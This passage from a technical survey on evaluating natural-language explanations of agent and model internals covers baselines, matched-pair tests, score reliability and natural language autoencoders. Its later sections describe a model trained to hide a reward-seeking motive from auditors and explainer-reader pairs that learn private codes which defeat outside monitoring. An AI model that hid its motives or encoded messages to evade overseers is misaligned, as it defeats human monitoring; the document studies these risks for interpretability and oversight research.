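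Unit descriptions need a similar check, even though the reader is predicting an activation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which language models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings matched or beat the models. Before crediting a description of a grid agent's unit with revealing something internal, a researcher can train a small classifier to predict the unit's activation from the latest frame. If the classifier succeeds, the test can be passed using the frame alone.

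#### Equal training

The comparison is fair only if both explainers have the same training examples, the same size and the same amount of tuning. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) met this standard, although it trained networks to predict actions directly, without descriptions. One predictor received the Sokoban board and the agent's current action, and another also received the agent's inner state. Both learned from the same recorded steps, and a prediction counted as correct only if all of the next five actions were right. For a MuZero agent, giving the predictor the most visited plan in the agent's search raised accuracy from 40% to 87%.

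The gains were moderate for two agents without an explicit planner. One was the same type as the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied. The other, IMPALA, had no memory, so its network computed its inner state entirely from the current board, and that state can't contain information the board lacks. At most, the network has put the information into a form that is easier to learn from, which Chung and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the gains. An inner state can therefore give better predictions than the observation in a fair test even if it adds no information.

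They also asked whether the agent would soon stand on a randomly chosen blue tile that had no effect on the reward. Using these two agents' inner states did not improve the predictions, probably because the agents ignored the tile. A question unrelated to the agent's choices is a poor test of a description.

#### DILLO and its baselines

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) claims that a robot policy's latent predicts outcomes better than images do. Its system, DILLO, is a language model that receives the latent and the robot's next few planned actions. It describes what will happen, such as the gripper moving left towards a ball, and judges whether the plan is good or bad. A larger teacher model wrote the training descriptions after seeing the outcome in the simulator, including the exact positions of the gripper and objects.

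The researchers extracted the directions of movement from each description and measured how many matched the simulator. The comparison models were ordinary Gemma models that received the current observation, either with three solved examples or with none. One comparison model also received the future observation and only had to caption it. The scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter versions, and the LIBERO row averages five groups of tasks.

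| Robot task | DILLO | Observation, three examples | Observation, no examples | Current and future observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Sweep-Into | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Drawer-Open | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| LIBERO | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

DILLO beat both observation-only models everywhere except on Sweep-Into. On Drawer-Open it also beat the model that saw the future, a result Pappa and colleagues emphasise, but it lost to that model on the two other single tasks and on all five LIBERO groups. The LIBERO figures may be wrong, because they are identical to those the paper gives for a different measure, which compares the text with the teacher's. One set is presumably a copying error.

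DILLO went through three stages of fine-tuning, two of them to imitate the teacher's descriptions, while the comparison models had at most three examples in a prompt. DILLO also received the planned actions, which are not among the comparison models' listed inputs. A plan to move the gripper left already contains much of a description that predicts the gripper will move left. In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of the comparison, the comparison models received coordinates as text and no images.

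The policy's encoder computes DILLO's latent from the current observation alone, so the latent can't contain information that the observation lacks. The result therefore shows that a trained model given the latent and the planned actions outperforms an untrained model given neither. A fair test would fine-tune the same Gemma model on the teacher's descriptions, with the observation and the planned actions as input. A second control would keep DILLO's planned actions and replace the latent with one from another moment. If the score hardly changed, the planned actions would account for most of it.

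DILLO's practical results don't depend on those baselines. When the robot used DILLO to choose among five candidate plans, its average success rate on LIBERO rose from 74.7% to 78.9%. A small network that received the same latents and plans but produced no descriptions gave no improvement (74.2%). DILLO's output is evidently useful for choosing plans, whichever of its inputs accounts for the gain.

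### Pairs of moments that look the same

If an agent has memory, a researcher can test descriptions of its internal states on pairs of moments when the agent sees the same thing but remembers something different. No description of the current frame alone can pass this test. The grid agent's junction is a good place to find such pairs.

1. Record episodes with the key in each room equally often.
2. Find junction moments from a north-key and a south-key episode with the same 147 observation numbers, the same previous action and the same step number.
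3. Give the explainer each internal state separately, without telling it which moments form a pair.
4. Give the reader the observation and the description, and ask which way the agent will turn.

Suppose the agent always remembers the key and turns the right way. The researcher collects 50 pairs of moments and tries three explainers. The first column of scores comes from ordinary episodes in which the key is in the north room 90% of the time.

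| Explainer | Ordinary episodes | Moments in pairs | Pairs with both turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "probably going to the north room, where keys usually are" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Names the room it reads from the agent's state | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Names the turn it reads from the agent's state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In ordinary episodes, the explainer that knows only where keys usually are scores higher than the one that identifies the room from the agent's state. In the paired episodes, the first explainer produces the same text both times, so the reader predicts the same turn twice and is right exactly once. An explainer that restates the observation fails in the same way.

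The explainer that reads the room led to two correct turns in 36 pairs, one in 12 pairs and none in 2 pairs, so the fraction of correct turns was (72 + 12)/100 = 0.84. If its text had been unrelated to the agent's memory, a pair would have been as likely to have two correct turns as two wrong ones, and a split of 36 to 2 would have been very unlikely.

The pairs do not detect an explainer that only names the next turn. To detect one, the researcher can move the test back to the locked door, where the agent has no key and has to turn round. If it always turns left, its next action is the same wherever the key is. The researcher then asks the reader which room the agent will enter. "The agent is about to turn left" now fits both moments, so its score falls to 0.50, while "heading back for the key in the north room" still lets the reader predict the room. The ambiguous moments in Zhang and colleagues'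 search-and-rescue task had the same structure.

A robot's camera never produces exactly the same image twice, so its pairs can only be approximate. The researcher can train a classifier to tell from the images alone which member of a pair is which. If it does better than chance on new pairs, the images still contain a clue that distinguishes the two members, and an explainer could use it too.

### Editing the state while the observation stays the same

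Matched pairs are hard to find when the agent always observes everything that matters, as in Sokoban. The researcher can instead change the internal state directly. The explainer describes the edited state, the reader gets the unchanged observation with the new description, and the agent continues from the edited state. An explainer given only the observation cannot detect the edit.

Bush and colleagues showed that such edits can work. They built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Their linear probes had already learned a direction in the agent's state for each possible plan at a square, including the plan never to use that square. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the plan to follow it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then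 solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edits | Route for a box | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were of similar size but used directions from untrained probes. Each figure covers 200 levels, although these were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 originals.

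Adding an explainer and a reader to this experiment, which had no written descriptions, would make it a demanding test. The reader, who sees the ordinary board, would have to predict the long route when the edit works and the short route when there is no edit. The test should also include edits that fail. An explainer that merely detected the edit and always announced the long route would be right 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route in layer 3, but only 56.2% of the time for boxes in layer 1. Random edits would help too, because an explainer may respond to any unusual state. Singh and colleagues found a similar confusion in four language models, which often reported that their activations had been tampered with when only the prompt had changed.

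In the grid world, the researcher can make the edit from real values by copying entries of the state from one member of a matched pair to the other. Copying the whole state would only recreate the other moment, because the observation is already the same, so copying part of it reveals more. Suppose the agent's state stores the key's location twice, and the policy uses only one copy. The researcher takes the north-key state and replaces the copy that the policy uses with the values from the south-key state, and the agent turns left. If the explainer has learned to read the other copy, it still writes "heading back for the key in the north room", and the reader wrongly predicts a right turn. That explainer would have passed the matched-pair test and beaten an explainer that sees only the latest frame, because its descriptions did come from the agent's state. Only the edit shows that they came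 from a part of the state that the agent doesn't act on.

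## Choosing human or model readers and checking that scores repeat

A change of reader alters the gain, and it can even reverse the ranking of two descriptions. Suppose the grid agent is working its way around a large room, and two explainers describe its state:

| Reader | "Following the right-hand rule" | "Keeping the wall on its right until it finds a doorway" |
|---|---|---|
| Person who knows the maze rule | 0.90 | 0.85 |
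| Person who doesn't | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With these invented scores, the first description is better for people who know mazes and much worse for everyone else. A score therefore depends on both the description and the class of readers. In the chess study by Cui and colleagues, students also seemed to benefit from different descriptions than o3 did.

### People, language models and trained networks

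| Reader | Suitable for | What can distort the score | A simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Claims that descriptions help users | Inattention, fatigue, learning during the test | Add items with obvious answers; compare the first half with the second |
| Experts | Descriptions with specialist terms | They know how a good agent plays | Include an agent that plays oddly |
| Language model | Comparing thousands of descriptions | It does the task itself or remembers the material | Use new layouts and a no-description baseline |
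| Network trained as a reader | Finding out whether the text carries any information | It learns cues that people would miss | Reword the test descriptions |

People improve during a test as they see more of the agent's behaviour, and they get worse as they tire. Either effect can look like a difference between descriptions if everyone sees explainer A's first and explainer B's second, so the researcher should vary the order. Neither effect occurs with a language model if each item starts a fresh conversation.

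A model reader's training data may include the test material, which researchers call contamination. Published chess puzzles and levels from popular environments are obvious risks. Comparing scores with the no-description baseline corrects for only part of the problem, because a description can trigger recall of a memorised puzzle that the model would not otherwise have recalled.

Readers also differ in how they follow instructions. The human readers in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had to rely on the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge only for what it left out. Instructions can also cover when to decline to answer. In one of Hong and Roth's experiments, GPT-4.1 answered 61% of questions without explanations and 76% with them. Its accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.59 when unanswered questions counted as wrong, but only from 0.73 to 0.77 on the questions it answered.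 Most of the gain came from answering more questions. A reader required to answer every question could have shown a much smaller gain from the same explanations.

Mills and colleagues regard people as the gold standard but used GPT-4 because people are expensive and slow. They wanted a capable, cheap reader that would be helped only by explanations people could also understand, though that last condition is hard to guarantee. Simpler tasks reduce the cost further. For detection, EleutherAI found that smaller, faster models gave reliable scores.

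The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the fourth type of reader. It trains networks with the same architecture as the model under study to predict that model's outputs. One network is given only the inputs, another is also given explanations, and the score is the difference in their accuracy. A reader trained this way can learn to use anything in the text that improves its predictions. If an explainer happened to write longer sentences before left turns, the network could learn to predict the turns by counting words. A high score would then show that the text contains information, but not that a person could find it.

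Whether to use human or model readers depends on the claim being tested. Testing the claim that people can supervise the grid agent by reading its descriptions requires human readers. If the claim is only that the text contains information about the state, a model is enough. Someone who wants a model to stand in for people should give both the same few hundred items, with and without descriptions, and compare their gains. If people gain 0.05 from explainer A and 0.15 from explainer B, while the model gains 0.12 from both, the model's gains can't be used to pick the explainer that helps people more. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems. Poché and colleagues tested four model readers, and three of them made the same prediction about 85% of the time, probably in part because they used the same shortcut.

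### Paying a crowd to label images

Good test design can make human readers much cheaper. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw a description and 15 images, then selected the images that matched the description. The score was the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Earlier crowd studies showed people only the images that most activated a neuron.

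One label cost $0.004, so three labels for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per description. A small random sample is cheaper but usually misses rare concepts.

#### Choosing the images

The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation. The ideal probability of choosing image $x_i$ is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the activation and $\bar{c}_i$ the concept label, each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The labels are what the workers are there to supply, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's guesses in their place. They drew a fifth of the sample uniformly in case SigLIP was wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability.

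Suppose a detector that needs little compute flags 20 of 1,000 frames from a grid agent as likely to show a key. The researcher draws half of the test frames from those 20 and half from the other 980. A flagged frame is 25 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so it gets a weight of 0.04. An unflagged frame is about half as likely, so it gets a weight of 1.96. If 45 flagged frames and one unflagged frame in 100 draws show a key, the estimated share of frames with a key is (45 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/100, or 3.8%. The one frame the detector missed adds more to the estimate than the other 45 together, so the estimate is still noisy if the detector is poor.

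This method needed about a thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The benefit depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. For concepts it recognised almost perfectly, the average error with 180 images fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. For concepts it could barely recognise, the error stayed at 27%. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing images by the neuron's squared activation alone, which worked less well but still beat uniform sampling. It is therefore an option for an agent whose observations no existing model can label.

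#### Correcting the workers' mistakes

The workers gave the wrong label about 23% of the time. At that rate, one worker labelling 1,000 frames, 20 of them with a key, would correctly mark about 15 of the 20 and wrongly mark about 225 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues collected three labels per image and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept was present:

$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\beta)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

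Here $a$ of $m$ workers selected the image, $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone labels the image. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, the probability that the concept is present is 0.66 if all three workers select the image, but only 0.15 if two of three do. A majority vote would treat both images as certain to contain the concept. A hybrid version uses SigLIP's estimate for $\beta$. If that estimate is 0.5, two votes out of three give a probability of 0.77.

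The correction cut the number of labels needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160, a factor of about 40. That paid for 1,000 descriptions, with 180 images per description and three workers per image. The descriptions came from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each network.

#### Which descriptions did best

| Method | ResNet-50, workers only | ViT-B-16, workers only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
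|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept each | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to its use of the whole range of activations. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant only in the hybrid version, which included SigLIP's guesses (without them, p = 0.06 and 0.43). As in Oikarinen and Weng's tests, those guesses may have biased the scores towards descriptions produced using SigLIP. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use generative language models, did no better than simpler methods. MAIA's description was sometimes "Undetermined Selectivity", which gives a worker nothing to look for.

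An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), provides a rough check on whether the ranking repeats. It used 90 images per description and two workers per image. Averaged over networks and ways of combining the labels, the same two methods came first and second in both versions, but MAIA was third in the earlier version and last in the final one. A study of this size is apparently enough to identify the best methods but not to rank the others.

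The workers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.19 for ViT-B-16 and 0.27 for ResNet-50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a separate set of neurons with clearer concepts, the workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77, so more careful raters would have helped. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions, and suggest using experts to rate specialised ones.

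They used the neurons with clearer concepts to find when people are worth paying for. With fewer than 100 labels per description, SigLIP alone was at least as accurate. Between 100 and 1,000, the hybrid did best, and above 1,000 the workers alone did best. These thresholds would probably be lower for concepts that SigLIP can't recognize. For the grid agent, the simulator supplies labels for descriptions such as "a key is visible", so the researcher can use human readers only for descriptions such as "the agent is nearly trapped".

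### When a second run gives a different score

The details of a test can also add noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change with these details, using features of sparse autoencoders in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure, purity. For purity, a language model judges which texts express the described concept, and the score is high if the feature is more active on those texts than on the rest.

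They varied one thing at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
- the sample, with five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

The reader was Gemini Flash throughout.

#### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

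$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall below 0 when repeated scores of the same feature differ more than scores of different features.

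| Unit | First run | Second run, stable test | Second run, unstable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with the first run | | 0.98 | −0.33 |

The average is 0.5 in every run of this invented example, even though the unstable test moves unit A from first place to last. The individual changes cancel out, and they do so more reliably with hundreds of units.

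#### The results

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.75 as good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
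| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation score, so the reader was responding to the meaning. Drawing a new random sample changed the scores greatly. For one Pythia feature, all five samples led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a variation that comparing the descriptions would not have revealed.

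A score that changes with the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. But the Pile and C4 both consist of general web text, and the ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the best ten on the other no more than expected by chance.

Across the five samples, detection's average score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but its ICC was only 0.18, so the scores of individual units repeated poorly. This may not matter to a researcher comparing two explainers over hundreds of units. It does matter when picking the ten best-described units for further study, because another sample could produce a different ten. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by dividing the overlap between two top-ten lists by the overlap expected by chance. With 239 features, two random lists share 0.4 features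 on average. For simulation, the overlap between samples was 0.8 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times on Apertus. Between different wordings, it was 28 times chance on Pythia and 44 times on Apertus.

The simulation result may be worse than a typical test would give. Its average varied widely across the five samples, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia. The averages followed almost the same pattern on Apertus, which should not happen if texts were drawn at random separately for hundreds of features. Perhaps the code chose texts in the same positions for every feature. Fuzzing's ICCs were low partly because its scores clustered just above chance, and even a little noise makes the ICC low when units hardly differ.

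Many published scores are used to compare types of sparse autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types, and the type accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and 3% or less in the other seven cases. So a difference between two papers' scores could easily come from their choice of texts.

#### Checking a new test

Their stability check is to repeat the test with several random samples and require an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-ten overlap of at least twice chance. Passing is a minimum condition, since a test can repeat its scores perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. They also ask researchers to report:

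- the corpus, with its name, size and domain;
- the number of activating examples and how they were chosen;
- the number of independent random draws, with an admission if there was only one;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap.

For an agent, the corpus is the set of levels or tasks, and a new draw means new episodes. The list should also include the reader's name and version. Van der Ben and colleagues left the reader out, perhaps because they never varied it.

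### How many items, and from how many episodes

A researcher with only one run can still estimate how much the score would vary with other test items. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent items, a good 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

A reader who is right on 16 of 20 items has an accuracy of 0.80, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.92, so the description could be nearly useless or excellent. If the reader is right on 160 of 200 items, the interval narrows to between 0.74 and 0.85.

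#### The same items with and without the description

Using the same items for the baseline usually makes the gain much more precise. Suppose a reader gets 60 of 100 items right without descriptions and 70 with them. If these were two separate sets of 100 items, the gain of 0.10 would have an interval of about −0.03 to 0.23. On the same items, the interval depends on how many predictions the descriptions corrected ($b$) and spoiled ($c$):

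$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \text{gain}^2\right)}$$

Pairing helps when the reader makes mostly the same predictions both times. If 12 predictions change from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, the standard error is 0.036 and the interval is 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero. If 30 change from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the interval is −0.04 to 0.24, no narrower than with separate items.

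Model readers add noise if their answers vary from one attempt to the next. For two language models answering the same 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the difference in their scores. Averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Repeating the question is therefore an easy way to make a test with few items more precise, but it can't make up for having too few situations.

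#### Resampling whole episodes

All these formulas assume independent items, and frames from one episode are not independent. If the reader misunderstands where the grid agent is going, it may be wrong for twenty frames in a row. A standard approximation for the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per episode and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation of the reader's successes within episodes. For 200 frames from ten episodes with $\rho = 0.3$, the result is 200/6.7, or about 30. The interval around an accuracy of 0.80 is then roughly 0.63 to 0.91 instead of 0.74 to 0.85.

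The bootstrap avoids having to estimate $\rho$:

1. From the $E$ recorded episodes, draw $E$ at random, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every test frame from each drawn episode, with the reader's predictions both with and without the description.
3. Calculate the gain on this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way, and cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) on why treating related items as independent makes error bars too small. With only ten episodes, even this interval tends to be too narrow, so recording more episodes is better than sampling more frames from each. In a test with matched pairs of moments, the resampling has to keep each pair together, and no episode should supply more than one pair. When the readers are people, the researcher also has to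 resample the people, because one person's predictions are not independent of each other.

Comparing many explainers also raises the risk of a false positive. Six explainers give 15 pairwise comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, including any that the researcher might otherwise leave out of the report.

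*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks all of this arithmetic by comparing two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A researcher can do the same for an agent by having one explainer describe two random halves of the episodes, then scoring the two sets of descriptions as if they came from rival explainers. If the intervals for the difference exclude zero much more often than one time in twenty over repeated splits, they are too narrow.

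### What to report

- **Reader:** the model's name and version, or the number of people, their expertise, pay and training.
- **Prompt:** the full instructions, what the reader saw besides the description, and whether it could decline to answer.
- **Sampling:** the agent, levels, number of episodes and frames, selection rule, number of random draws, and the ICC between them.
- **Baselines:** the scores with no description, with a swapped description and with an observation-only explainer, all on the same items.
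- **Intervals:** a 95% interval for each gain from resampling whole episodes, with the numbers of predictions corrected and spoiled.

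## Training the explainer on the reader's score

A researcher can train the explainer using the reader's score as the reward. This takes far less human effort than writing example descriptions, and the score usually goes up. But the explainer then learns to write whatever improves the reader's predictions, even if it is false. If the reader is trained at the same time, the two can also come to use words in ways that nobody else would understand. For example, the grid agent's explainer could write "south" whenever the key was in the north room, and the reader could learn to interpret "south" as "north".

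### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that learn together. One is an explainer that turns an activation vector into text, and the other is a reader that rebuilds the vector from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. They applied it to language models, so a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 takes the place of the agent. The training works as follows:

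1. Run the model on ordinary text and save its activation vector at one token, from a layer about two thirds of the way through. Rescale the vector to length 1.
2. Have another model write a short summary of the text up to that token, guessing what a language model would be thinking about there. Train the explainer to produce the summary from the vector, and the reader to produce the vector from the summary.
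3. Stop using the summaries. For each new vector, let the explainer write several descriptions.
4. Have the reader turn each description into a vector, and measure its squared distance from the original.
5. Adjust the reader to reduce this error. Reward the explainer for descriptions that led to small errors, and penalise it for drifting from the style it learned in step 2.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until training ends. A low error does not require readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the explainer's text turned into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved.

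#### Variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is in effect a simulation score for a whole vector:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the true vector, $\hat{h}$ is the reader's reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. A reader that always answers with the average vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average vector has a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Training on the summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later steps raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

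FVE can be high even when the descriptions make the error that matters most. Suppose 70% of the variance in the grid agent's state depends on the agent's position and direction, 2% on which room held the key, and 28% on things the descriptions leave out. The key is in each room equally often, and the descriptions always get the position right. The table compares the reader trained alongside the explainer with a literal reader, which takes the words at face value.

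| What the explainer writes about the key | FVE, reader trained with the explainer | FVE, literal reader |
|---|---|---|
| The right room | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A room chosen at random | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Always the wrong room | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The trained reader learns to ignore random claims, so they don't lower the explainer's score. It also learns to reverse claims that are always wrong, so these raise the score as much as true ones do, even though a person who believed them would predict the wrong turn at every junction.

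Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves the general version. Let $E$ be the explainer, $R$ the reader and $\sigma$ any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "north" and "south". If the explainer applies the rule and the reader undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ E) = R \circ E$$

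The reconstructions are identical, so every score calculated from them is identical too. This means no FVE, however high, guarantees that an outside reader will understand the text correctly. The proof doesn't show whether training produces such codes, which experiments would have to test.

### Evidence that the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what information the activations should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden.

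For a harder test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with the model that graded its answers, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but weaker evidence that the information came from the activations, because the explainer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive and may have drawn on its own weights instead.

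In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a case in which descriptions helped a reader more than the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so the documents contained information that the weaker reader missed.

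In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all scores improved during the first 100 iterations of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the periods of books and the methods behind maths answers, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One possible reason is that the explainer has limited space and drops facts that contribute little to the vector. A separate test of the descriptions is therefore a better guide than FVE to when to stop training.

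#### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

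Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The grid agent's reversed room names are a simple example, since they identify the state perfectly without describing it correctly.

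Compute is another limit. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The explainer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every moment of a long recording is impractical.

### Starting from strange summaries

The explainer first learns from another model's guesses, so its later descriptions might just repeat them. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries and keeping the rest of the training almost the same.

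The explainer first learned from summaries that all had an added sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and it came to end every description with that sentence. After fewer than 100 of the 780 iterations of reinforcement learning, the sentence had disappeared. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reader no information about a particular vector, so the explainer could earn more reward by using the space for something else.

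The researchers then had the summaries express a love of Carthage through metaphors in the explanation, such as comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. These metaphors were harder to separate from the useful content, but they also mostly disappeared. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned it, neither with affection.

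Training evidently removes content that wastes space, but it may not remove false content that varies with the input, because the reader can learn from it. Denamganaï reports a third experiment, in which an autoencoder trained on deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge accepted only 0.7% of its claims, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain part of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last word reached 0.67.

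These results come from a small model and a small training set. They suggest that a researcher studying an agent shouldn't expect training to correct false starting descriptions. If the summaries give the key's location even when the agent has no memory of it, the explainer may learn to name a room whatever the state contains.

### Rewarding correct predictions of the agent's decision

The explainer can also be rewarded for how well the reader predicts what the agent does. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer this way on StarCraft combat and on multiple-choice questions in professional subjects and mathematics.

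The explainer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, receives the context but not the agent's decision. In StarCraft, the context is the preceding states, actions and rewards. A reader then receives the context and the explanation and scores each possible decision. The reward for each sentence of the explanation is the change it produces in the score of the agent's actual decision. For example, if a sentence about a wounded enemy raises the probability of that decision from 0.30 to 0.55, the reward is 0.25. The explainer also receives a reward at the end if the predicted decision is correct.

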